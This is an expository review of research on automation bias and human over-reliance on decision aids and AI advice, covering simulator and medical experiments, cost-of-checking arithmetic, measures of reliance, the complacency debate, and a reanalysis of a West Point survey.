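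People may also trust one function of an aid and not another. Bahner and colleagues gave half of their students a training session in which the aid failed to announce two faults. When the aid later missed another fault, 18% of these students overlooked it, compared with 80% of the others. But the training did not make students warier of the aid's diagnoses, and the two groups were about equally likely to follow a wrong one.

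### The effort of checking

People may check less when checking takes more effort. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the simplest diagnoses required two readings to check, and students opened 97.6% of the readings they needed. For diagnoses that required three or four readings, the figure fell to 93.1%. The most complex cases required two readings and two changes to the system's settings to see how it responded, and students completed 91.1% of these steps.

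In complex cases, the students with the most automated aid skipped the most checking steps. This aid carried out the whole repair once they approved the diagnosis. They usually opened the readings but skipped the steps that required changing settings. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students had become used to leaving such actions to the aid and carried the habit over into checking.

People can reasonably skip some checks. Over the session, students learned to check more efficiently. They opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, and opened the essential ones as often as before. Whether it is also reasonable to skip essential checks depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

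The effort of checking cannot be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students followed wrong instructions they could have checked at a glance. The differences between simple and complex diagnoses are also fairly small, although a warning to check every diagnosis may have kept them small. Doctors or pilots without a recent reminder might skip more checks.

### Sharing responsibility with the machine

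People can doubt an aid and still feel that it is responsible for watching the gauges. Skitka's students underestimated the aid's reliability, but many still left the watching to it. In a questionnaire, she asked whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors. The correlation with commission errors was 0.66, the highest in her table.

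Psychologists had already found a similar effect in groups, where people often put in less effort than they would alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watched a screen to detect brief flashes and made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. The spreading of a duty across a group is known as diffusion of responsibility. An aid that announces events may have the same effect as a colleague who is also watching.

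Skitka also tested whether a second person would help. In her study, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with one student in each pair flying the simulated aircraft while the other helped to monitor it and did multiplication problems. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and the pairs did not do significantly better than the students who worked alone.

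This is surprising if each person watches independently. A person who misses 1.85 of six events misses about 31% of them, so two such people would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time ($0.31 \times 0.31$), or 0.6 events out of six. The second student may have been too busy with arithmetic to help, each may have relied on the other, or the aid's silence may have reassured them both. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so it does not show that people share responsibility with a machine as they do with a colleague.

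The evidence that shared responsibility keeps people from checking is weaker than the evidence on attention. The correlation comes from questions students answered after the task, when those who had followed the aid might naturally say they had left the job to it. The 1998 flight simulation, which tried to make pilots accountable, also gave this explanation little support. A better test would keep the aid the same and vary who is responsible for monitoring the gauges.

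### Text without a gauge

Some of the causes above apply more clearly than others to language models, because a model's answer often comes without a separate source to check it against.

The effort of checking almost certainly discourages people from checking AI output too. A lawyer who asks a model to summarise a contract has to read the contract to check the summary, without knowing which clause the model may have got wrong. The students Manzey tested needed at most four readings for a check and had learned which ones mattered. If they skipped more steps when a check needed two extra actions, the lawyer has a much stronger reason to skip her check. The experiments cover too small a range of effort to predict how often she would skip it.

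She could also skim the relevant clause and miss an exception because she has already read in the summary that either party can end the contract with 30 days' notice. The students made a similar mistake when they opened the nitrogen reading and reported the normal value that the aid's diagnosis implied. But they were reading gauges, and people may process a page of text differently.

If the lawyer asks a general question and has no document to consult, the only contrary evidence may be what she already knows. The pathology experiment is closer to this situation, because the experts had only the image and their own judgement to set against the AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own unaided estimate did. They attribute this to anchoring, the tendency of later judgements to shift towards a piece of information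 already seen. Anchoring can affect someone who examines the evidence carefully, so with AI text it may matter more than a failure to look at the evidence. However, the AI in that experiment gave only a number, and a written argument could have a larger or smaller effect.

The preference for action matters most when a model proposes a step, such as sending a message or changing a prescription, and the alternative is to do nothing. It has little effect on how people use a summary. A user who hands a whole task to a model may also feel less responsible for the result than Skitka's students did for their gauges, but the evidence that feeling less responsible makes people check less was already weak in the original setting.

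Trust may be harder to correct when the aid produces text. In Manzey's simulation, the alarm stayed on after a wrong repair, so students found out that the aid had failed. The reader of a summary may never learn that a sentence is false, because no alarm signals the error. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people become attentive again when they discover a failure, so users of a model whose errors stay hidden could become steadily less careful even if the model is often wrong. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that people trust each function of an aid separately. If so, a lawyer who finds an invented court case in a model's output may check every citation from then on but still accept the model's account of the contract without checking it.

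## When following wrong advice is a bias and when it is reasonable reliance

A lawyer who accepts a model's wrong summary of a contract has made an error, but the error alone does not establish that she relied on the model too much. If the model is nearly always right and a check means rereading 80 pages, accepting the summary may have been a sensible decision that turned out badly. To get from her error to a bias, a researcher needs four premises:

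1. The advice was wrong.
2. Evidence against it was available to her.
3. Checking that evidence was worth the cost.
4. She would have been right without the advice.

If all four hold, it is fair to say that she relied on the model too much, but each is open to objection.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

An experimenter who plants wrong advice knows it is wrong, but the person who receives it doesn't. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object to judging reliance by its outcome. They imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By that standard, a loan officer who follows the AI both times has relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although she could not have told the two cases apart.

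Fok and Weld prefer to judge a person's strategy for relying on AI. By their standard, she should accept advice when she can expect the AI to do better than she would. If she is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, she should defer to it when unsure, and her choice is still appropriate on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

What a user can expect from advice depends on what she knows about the case. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but errs in snow, where experienced photographers override it. A photographer who knows about the problem but leaves the automatic setting on in snow has relied on it too much, however good its overall record.

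Evidence against the advice changes the expectation in the same way. Suppose an aid is wrong in 1% of cases, and a certain warning sign appears in half of the cases where the aid is wrong and in 1% of those where it is right. Once the sign has appeared, the probability that the aid is wrong is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.34$$

Someone who sees a sign that the aid may be wrong, but follows it because the aid is right 99% of the time, is using the wrong figure. The strong form of automation bias, in which people know of contrary evidence and follow the aid anyway, is therefore much harder to defend than the weak form. The second officer of the Royal Majesty had several such signs.

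The second premise is weak because evidence can count as "available" merely by being somewhere on a screen. After an accident, investigators know which reading mattered, but the operator had to pick it out from many that agreed with the aid. The reading that contradicted the aid may also have been faulty. Skitka told her students that the gauges were always right, so they could conclude that the aid was wrong whenever it disagreed with a gauge, but a pilot has to allow for a broken gauge.

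### When checking pays

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on four quantities. Let $a$ be the aid's accuracy, $d$ the chance that a check catches an error, $L$ the loss from an uncaught error and $c$ the cost of checking. A check pays if

$$(1 - a) \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose an uncaught error takes an office worker 100 minutes to repair, and a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. The left side of the rule is then the time a check saves on average. The table shows what happens over 1,000 cases if she always chooses the option, checking or not checking, that takes less total time on average.

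| Aid's accuracy | Wrong answers | Minutes saved per check | Cheaper course | Wrong answers she accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 8 | Check | 20 |
| 95% | 50 | 4 | Check | 10 |
| 98% | 20 | 1.6 | Don't check | 20 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.8 | Don't check | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.08 | Don't check | 1 |

When an aid is more than 97.5% accurate, checking its answers takes more time than it saves. With the 99% aid, checking everything would take 2,000 minutes and save 800, so she does better to accept every answer, including the ten that are wrong. Someone who relies sensibly on a good aid will therefore miss some errors.

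Under this rule, the worker accepts 20% of the wrong answers from the 90% aid and 100% of those from the 99% aid. A researcher who measured only her response to wrong advice would conclude that the better aid had made her biased. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. People who sensibly check a good aid less would produce the same pattern, though Kahn and her co-authors call the finding paradoxical.

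Under this rule, some people who follow wrong advice should still have checked it. If an uncaught error lost 10,000 minutes instead of 100, checking would be worthwhile until the aid's accuracy passed 99.975%. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine risks far more than that, and looking at another indicator takes seconds, so the time needed to check does not excuse the pilots who acted on the false fire message. Skitka's students are a less certain case. Their errors look careless because they thought nearly one instruction in five was wrong and could check with a glance, but a mistake lost them only a point in a simulation.

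*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. Both changes are in the direction the rule requires, but people can respond this way and still check too little.

The loss from a missed error may also fall on someone other than the person who should have caught it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes shallow review as rational for a well-meaning reviewer when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of handing work to an AI, gives the worker and the institution separate payoffs. Skipping a check may therefore be reasonable for an employee even when it harms her employer. In that case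 the problem is her incentives, and teaching her about cognitive bias would not solve it.

In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a worker who catches an error has to redo the task herself. If that takes 30 minutes in the office example, catching an error saves 70 minutes instead of 100, which lowers the threshold for skipping checks to an accuracy of about 96.4%. The worker in this model also has to decide how thoroughly to check, since a quick look finds the obvious errors, while deeper checks require recomputation or an outside expert.

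Checking an AI's output can take almost as much work as doing the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on the use of AI in regulated firms, contrasts extracting fields from documents with work that depends heavily on judgement. A tool for extracting fields is worthwhile even if people review every output, because checking a field takes much less work than finding it. In judgement-heavy work, a full review takes nearly as much work as making the decision, so the tool is not worthwhile.

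Checking an aid's advice can teach the user something that helps with later cases, but the check is not always worthwhile. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models the role of the person receiving help and let them pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios. In one of the 32, the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models ran it. One of the six saw the collaborator pass and then chose perfectly, so the waste could not be detected from its final choices. The arithmetic of the scenarios applies to anyone, although the deciders in this study were models rather than people.

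### Whether the person would have been right alone

Some people who follow wrong advice would have made a mistake without it, like the pilots who shut down the wrong engine with only a paper checklist. Recording people's judgements before they see the advice identifies these cases. But a correct first judgement may be a lucky guess, like that of the trainee who deferred to a far more accurate AI, and giving it up may then be reasonable.

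Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a definition that takes this into account. They measure how often a person ends up with the AI's answer when it differs from their own. With $I$ for the person's initial answer, $A$ for the advice and $F$ for the final answer, the reliance level is

$$\gamma = \Pr(F = A \mid A \neq I)$$

They compare this with the level of reliance of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and always picks the one with the better expected result. A person over-relies only if her level of reliance is higher than the ideal one.

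Guo and colleagues' definition can reverse the verdict reached by counting how often people follow wrong advice. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 70 of them. If nothing about the cases indicates which 70, the doctor's best policy is to accept the advice every time. She will be right 70 times and follow wrong advice 30 times. A second doctor accepts the advice in 70 cases that she picks at random. She will be right about 58 times, by accepting about 49 correct answers and rejecting about 9 wrong ones. She follows wrong advice only about 21 times, so a count of negative consultations makes her look less biased than the first doctor, although she makes about 12 more mistakes. By Guo and colleagues' definition, she under-relies on the AI.

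Now suppose the scans do contain enough information to tell when the AI is right. An ideal doctor would accept the advice in exactly those 70 cases and get all 100 right. The second doctor's reliance level is also 70%, so she neither over-relies nor under-relies. She loses 42 right answers because she accepts the advice in the wrong cases, so advising her to trust the AI less would not help. Guo and colleagues call this kind of loss discrimination loss and distinguish it from reliance loss, which comes from accepting advice too often or too seldom.

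However, the ideal decision-maker is a very demanding standard. She knows how often the AI and the person are right in each kind of case, and participants in a short experiment have little chance to learn this. They may do worse than she would only because they lack this knowledge.

### The dispute over complacency

Complacency raises the same difficulty. The human factors researchers Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that their colleagues were inferring complacency from missed failures without working out how often an ideal operator would have checked the instruments. An operator with several instruments cannot watch them all at once, and so will miss some failures even on the best schedule. They wrote that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", as quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on safety investigations.

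*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides a standard of this kind for a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks. When the researchers applied it to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, perhaps because they were still learning the task. Complacency should have made it less efficient as the automation kept working.

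In this model, the best schedule for checking the automation was the same however reliable the automation was. A rule that accounts for the effort of checking calls for fewer checks on a more reliable aid. An operator could therefore be complacent by one standard but not the other, so researchers need to state which standard they are using before they call an operator complacent.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further and treated complacency as a folk model, an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. They objected that such a model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things that researchers can measure. Saying that a crew missed a loss of altitude because they were complacent adds little to saying that they missed it. They also considered folk models impossible to falsify, since no missed failure can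 count against the theory if every missed failure counts as complacency. They further objected that people apply these models to situations they were never meant to cover. They proposed that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 with a defence of three of the field's main concepts: situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that these concepts rest on a large body of experiments, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports and can tell them apart from performance itself. If so, the concepts can explain performance instead of renaming it, and an experiment can prove a claim about them wrong. Complacency was not one of the three, so the defence applies to it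 only by analogy.

The logs from Manzey's laboratory are a better defence. They measure monitoring on earlier faults, separately from the error that monitoring is supposed to explain. Predictions based on them can also be proved wrong, as the one about a longer record of correct advice was. Moray and Inagaki's objection is harder to answer, because the logs show that some students checked less than others but not how much checking was enough.

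### Anchoring, deference and algorithm aversion

People may rely too much on an AI's advice for reasons that have little to do with automation. One possible reason is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have seen. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in 1974 with numbers irrelevant to the question. Rosbach and colleagues cite work that treats anchoring as a facet of automation bias, but an experiment can separate the two. Researchers could show one group an estimate from an AI and another group the same figure, labelled as random. If both groups move equally towards the figure, the AI label had no additional effect.

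Moving towards a number is not always a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of advice of 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, because the errors in two independent estimates partly cancel out. If neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

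where $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_A$ are the typical sizes of the person's and the adviser's errors. Equal errors give 0.5. If the AI's errors are half as large as the person's, the best weight is 0.8.

People usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues see moderate anchoring both in the nearly equal weight given to the AI's estimate in their own experiment and in the average weight of 0.54 in a study of general practitioners who estimated cancer risk. Both weights are close to what a sensible doctor would give an adviser as accurate as she is, so they are weak evidence of bias unless the AI was clearly less accurate than the doctors.

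People also defer to colleagues, textbooks and specialists. To test whether they defer more to machines, a researcher can give two groups the same advice with the same stated accuracy, telling one group that it comes from a machine and the other that it comes from a human expert. If both groups follow wrong advice equally often, they may still be relying on it too much, but not because they think it comes from a machine.

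Algorithm aversion is the opposite error to automation bias, and only correct advice can reveal it. People show it when they reject a correct answer more often if it comes from an algorithm than if it comes from a person. Someone who rejects both equally is attached to her own opinion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress. The crew clearly rejected correct output, but nobody can tell whether they would have believed a human lookout.

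Low automation bias does not imply high aversion. A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong, like the second doctor above, can follow much of the wrong advice and also reject much of the right advice.

### West Point cadets and the general public

Kahn and colleagues looked for both errors in the same people. In May 2025, they surveyed 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an earlier survey in nine countries.

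Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice trials with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

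The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to determine the answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%.

Kahn and colleagues write that these percentages cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals are too large for that. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easy rounds and should have received AI advice in four-ninths of them, or about 524. The reported total of 516 is close to this count, which includes all easy rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The public's total fits the same calculation.

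The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often wrong advice misled participants, because the advice was right in about half of these trials. A separate analysis of trials with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex and other differences, found rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Even these rates may understate switching, since some participants had already given the wrong answer and could not switch away from a right one.

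The figures for rejected advice have a worse problem. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. But cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so in most trials with correct advice they had probably already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a paper on how people judge AI advice about rare and common outcomes, excludes such cases from its measures because one cannot tell from agreement whether a person relied on the AI.

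If cadets were also right 77% of the time before they saw the advice in the easy rounds, they already agreed with the AI in roughly 199 of the 258 trials. That leaves about 59 in which the AI could have corrected them, and they refused the correction in about 30. By the same reasoning, they followed wrong advice in 20 of about 199 trials where they had started out right. Cadets may therefore have rejected correct advice at a higher rate than they followed wrong advice, roughly 50% against 10%, but the published 44.4% does not measure this. These estimates could be well off, because the time limit and the obscured features may have made the easy rounds harder than practice.

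The difference between cadets and the public is better supported, although its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain it. However, the public identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly in practice, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of their switches may have been reasonable. Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for group membership, which counts against this explanation, but five practice trials are a crude measure of skill. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets, when AI chatbots were not yet widespread.

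Other results suggest that the cadets were using the advice sensibly. Across all rounds, they changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. Under the cost-of-checking rule, people should rely more on an adviser that is more likely to be accurate, as the cadets did. The public changed their answers about equally often in both conditions.

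People changed their answers about as often for an AI as for a human analyst. Cadets did so in 6.5% of cases with an AI and 6.1% with an analyst, and members of the public in 12.1% with an AI and 11.1% with an analyst. Neither difference was statistically significant. Ordinary deference therefore explains the switches better than a special trust in machines does. The results also give little support for algorithm aversion, which would have made people less willing to switch for an AI.

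### What a study needs before it can claim a bias

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) argues that a study needs an unaided baseline, preferably from the same people. The baseline should also show whether participants had any skill at the task, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited novices, who may be guessing before they see the advice.

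To attribute an error to automation, a study also needs a group that receives the same advice from a person. The West Point experiment had one, but its main analysis of right and wrong advice covers only advice from the AI. People may have been more easily misled by the AI and more readily corrected by the human analyst, and the overall switching rates cannot rule this out.

Finally, participants must receive both correct and wrong advice, in proportions that match what the researchers tell them about the aid. If a study gives only wrong advice, a participant who switches answers in response to 30% of it gets the same score whether they would have switched for 90% of correct advice, which would show that they tell the two apart fairly well, or for only 30%. The advice in the West Point study was right only half the time, even when participants had read that the adviser was extensively tested.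 A participant who believed that description and deferred to the adviser was acting sensibly on the information given, but would still have been counted as biased.

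## Why information systems research assumed that advice was correct

A study that gives people only correct advice cannot detect automation bias. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2021) write that most earlier information systems (IS) research assumed that a system's advice was "correct and beneficial". IS is an academic field close to business studies that examines how people and organisations use computer systems. By 2021, psychologists had been studying wrong advice from automation for almost 30 years.

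### Right and wrong advice, right and wrong judgements

Jussupow and colleagues consider a physician who compares her first diagnosis with a system's advice. The diagnosis and the advice can each be right or wrong, so there are four situations.

| First judgement | Advice | Their name for it | What she should do | Who had studied it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Confirmation I | Keep her judgement | IS researchers |
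| Wrong | Right | Disconfirmation I | Accept the advice | IS researchers |
| Right | Wrong | Disconfirmation II | Reject the advice | Psychologists, using human advisers |
| Wrong | Wrong | Confirmation II | Notice that both are wrong | Some IS researchers, and human factors researchers |

Traditional information systems (IS) research on decision support dealt with correct advice. The researchers worried that people would not think about the advice carefully enough to benefit from it. Other IS researchers studied biases for and against algorithms, often to explain why people reject good advice. Some of them also studied misleading advice, but only when it did not completely contradict what the person already thought.

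A negative consultation can occur only when a person's first judgement is right and the advice is wrong. For this situation, Jussupow and colleagues list only psychological studies of advice from other people. They place research on automation bias under cases where the judgement and the advice are both wrong. This is hard to defend, because the works they place there include the 2012 medical review by Goddard and colleagues, which recommends counting switches from right to wrong. Medical researchers had therefore already considered these switches, which IS researchers may have neglected.

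### How the assumption took hold

Much early work concerned expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Klein and Jiang (1999) describe these systems in *User perception of expert system advice* as a major investment that is worthwhile only if people use the advice, so they studied whether novices saw any value in it. A researcher with this aim would most readily see failure in a user who ignores the system.

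The way expert systems worked also made their advice easier to trust. Jussupow and colleagues compare rule-based systems in radiology with newer ones that learn from data. In a rule-based system, the knowledge comes from human experts, users can trace the program's reasoning, and errors follow fixed patterns. A system that learns from data is usually more accurate, but distortions in the data can cause errors that neither developers nor physicians can predict. The older systems often raised many false alarms, but users had a better chance of learning where they went wrong.

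Researchers also studied explanations as a way to persuade users to accept advice. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate a system's output. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and explanations that justified the advice changed attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expected similar results in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In such fields, researchers can measure whether people accept advice much more easily than whether the advice is right.

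Later studies had similar aims. Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, proposed using explanations to increase shoppers' trust in programs that recommend products. In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (2006), experts who used explanations of a system's recommendation adhered to it more closely. Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, found that experts were more critical than novices and harder for a system to persuade. Acceptance, trust and persuasion are good outcomes if the system is right, but if it is wrong, the experts' resistance is an advantage and an explanation that overcomes it does harm.

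Researchers could measure reliance without considering whether the advice was correct, because the usual measures, such as the weight of advice and the switch fraction, do not depend on this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction as how often people change their first answer to match the AI's.

Studies of algorithm aversion and trust often used good advice too. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a plan for a programming experiment, discusses two examples. In one, people who had read about how AI works delegated 14.1 percentage points more of their decisions to it. In the other, explanations raised the median weight of advice by about 31 points. There is little evidence that the AI gave bad advice in either study. The extra reliance may have been an improvement, but the results cannot show whether the same people would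 have accepted more bad advice.

Schemmer and colleagues suggest two further reasons why IS researchers paid little attention to automation bias. Early AI often performed poorly, so under-reliance was the more prominent problem. And if researchers assume that advice is always correct, people should always agree with it, so over-reliance is impossible by definition.

These two reasons are hard to reconcile. An AI that performs poorly often gives wrong advice, which should have made researchers less willing to assume that advice was correct. Poor performance can explain why users' scepticism attracted attention, but not why researchers considered it a mistake. The second reason explains why the assumption lasted, because studies designed around correct advice could not reveal the harm that wrong advice does.

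### Researchers who did study wrong advice

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen had questioned the assumption much earlier, in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (1989). They argued that decision aids depend more than most other information systems on algorithms that sometimes give wrong advice. They showed that a person with an aid can do worse than the same person without one, even if the aid alone is much more accurate than the person. The aid's usefulness depends heavily on whether the user can tell when she or the aid is likely to be wrong.

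An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an aid answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 38% of the questions. If the user settles these disagreements at random, she will be right 75% of the time, which is better than working alone but worse than copying the aid. If the aid's mistakes are persuasive and she picks the right answer in only a third of the disagreements, her accuracy will fall to about 69%, slightly below the 70% she achieves alone.

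Ten years later, *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) applied a psychological theory of persuasion to people's agreement with wrong advice. *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998) had found that 84 participants considered an expert system more objective and rational than a human adviser who gave the same arguments. These beliefs may not change what people do, since participants in the West Point experiment switched about as often for a human analyst as for an AI.

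The leading IS journals also published some studies that did not assume advice was beneficial. Jussupow and colleagues cite work by Xiao and Benbasat on deceptive product recommendations and on warnings that might help shoppers detect them. They also cite a 2013 study by Adomavicius and colleagues on whether recommender systems anchor consumers' preferences. However, there is often no correct answer to how much a shopper should like a product, so such studies cannot always separate right advice from wrong the way a medical experiment can.

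*Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection* refers to a long debate over whether decision support systems make decisions more effective or efficient. But doubting that a system helps is different from studying its errors, because a program that only organises data for a manager may be useless without ever giving her wrong advice.

Jussupow and colleagues cite two broad reviews as examples for their claim about the field. *Cognition Matters* (Davern, Shaft and Te'eni, 2012) traces the history of research on how people think when they develop and use information systems. *A Critical Analysis of Decision Support Systems Research Revisited* (Arnott and Pervan, 2014) reports that almost half of the recent articles on decision support were design science, in which researchers build and evaluate new systems. Neither abstract mentions an assumption that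 advice is correct. Jussupow and colleagues do not count how many studies included wrong advice, so their "most" is an informed judgement about the literature.

### A study of 1.2 million prescriptions

Jussupow and colleagues cite *Investigating Physicians' Compliance with Drug Prescription Notifications* (Heart, Parmet and colleagues, 2011) as an example of research that assumed advice was correct. At an Israeli health maintenance organisation, which insures and treats patients, software recorded 1.21 million prescriptions by 647 physicians over 40 weeks in 2005 and 2006. If a physician chose a drug for which the organisation preferred a substitute, the system displayed a message asking whether she had considered the substitute. If she kept her choice, she had to explain why on a form that managers could read.

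The study by Heart and colleagues fits the description in many ways. Its main outcome was compliance, and it also measured how much money the organisation saved. They call a refusal "reactance", meaning resistance by people who feel that someone is threatening their autonomy. They did not assess whether a switch was good or bad for the patient.

But the physicians did not always follow the advice, and Heart and colleagues did not claim that they should. When physicians had first chosen another drug, they switched to a generic substitute, which had the same chemical formula as the original drug, 63% of the time. They switched to a different drug that was supposed to have similar effects only about 9% of the time. They also took longer to accept one of these than to refuse it, even though refusing meant filling in the form. Heart and colleagues concluded that compliance was selective and thoughtful,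 and that physicians may have doubted whether some substitutes were adequate.

The study therefore only partly fits the assumption. Heart and colleagues treated compliance as the goal, but they recognised that a physician could have good reasons to refuse. Their records contain a first choice, the advice and a final choice for each prescription, but to count positive and negative consultations, they would also have needed to know which drug was better for the patient.

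### An experiment with deliberately wrong advice

Jussupow and colleagues designed an experiment to study what the field had neglected. Their participants were 47 novice physicians, 26 of them medical students and 21 with six months to a year of clinical experience. Each participant examined lung scans from three patients and decided whether each one had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Two of the patients had COPD and one was healthy. Two specialists had chosen all three as clear cases.

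For the first patient, participants saw only the scan. For the other two, they also saw a table of measurements that a machine learning system had predicted from the scan, and a recommendation of "COPD" or "NO COPD". The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves so that one was right and the other wrong, in random order. They told participants that the AI was 90% accurate. The scan and the measurements always indicated the correct diagnosis.

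The table shows how often each group was right. It includes 12 radiologists, averaging about nine years' experience, whom the researchers tested as a check.

| Group | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 47 novices | 76.6% | 90.5% | 54.5% |
| Students | 80.8% | 87.0% | 45.8% |
| Novices with clinical experience | 71.4% | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| 12 radiologists | 83.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% |

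The figures for advice leave out a few novices who said they had not noticed it.

Wrong advice lowered the novices' accuracy by 22 points, a statistically significant difference. The 14-point gain from correct advice was only marginally significant, and it may have come partly from practice or from the measurements, which participants did not have for the first patient. Participants who received wrong advice did worse than they had on the first patient, even though they had more evidence for the correct diagnosis.

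The researchers also worked out participants' first judgements from what they said aloud. Of the 44 novices who noticed the wrong advice, 36 had first reached the correct diagnosis, but only 24 gave it as their final answer, so at least 12 of the 36, or a third, switched from right to wrong. The other eight novices began with the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. Some of them may have taken it from the advice, which was on the screen from the start. A count of negative consultations would leave out any such cases.

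Deferring to the AI could seem reasonable, since the novices were right about 77% of the time on their own and had read that the AI was right 90% of the time. But they could also check its advice against a scan and a table of measurements. Their comments as they worked show how they used that evidence.

### How the physicians reasoned

Jussupow and colleagues identified five patterns of reasoning.

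| Pattern | What the physician did |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmation | Found that the AI agreed with her diagnosis, which she had based either on the data or on the AI's advice |
| Belief conformity | Compared her confidence in herself with her confidence in the AI, without checking the data again |
| Self-justification | Went back over her own reasoning and the data behind it |
| System-justification | Looked for evidence that the AI was right, or for a reason why it had made a mistake |
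| Active consideration | Checked both her own reasoning and the AI's advice against the data |

One participant concluded that a patient probably had COPD, then noticed that the AI disagreed. She wondered how accurate she and the tool were, and said that in a clinic she would ask an expert. She then chose "NO COPD" without looking at the data again, although her first diagnosis had been correct.

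Another participant noticed that one measurement was too high for a healthy person, but the AI had reported no COPD. As a compromise, he diagnosed emphysema, a form of lung damage that can be a symptom of COPD. This diagnosis explained the damage he could see without contradicting the AI, but it could have left the patient without treatment for COPD.

Both physicians knew that the evidence was against the AI's answer. In Manzey's life-support simulation, by contrast, most of the people who checked everything and still followed the aid could not correctly recall the readings. The type of evidence may explain the difference, because a novice who sees damage on a scan may doubt her own interpretation, whereas a student who reads a gauge correctly has little reason to doubt the number. People could therefore be more likely to deliberately discount evidence that takes skill to interpret, although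 a few transcripts are not enough to establish how common this is.

Physicians sometimes rejected wrong advice for bad reasons. One participant decided that a single measurement had misled the AI, although that measurement was consistent with the correct diagnosis. She reached the right answer, but the same reasoning could have led her to dismiss correct advice. Satisfaction was also a poor sign of sound reasoning, since physicians who explained the advice away like this rated their satisfaction with their decisions at 4.13 on average, compared with 3.58 for those who used active consideration.

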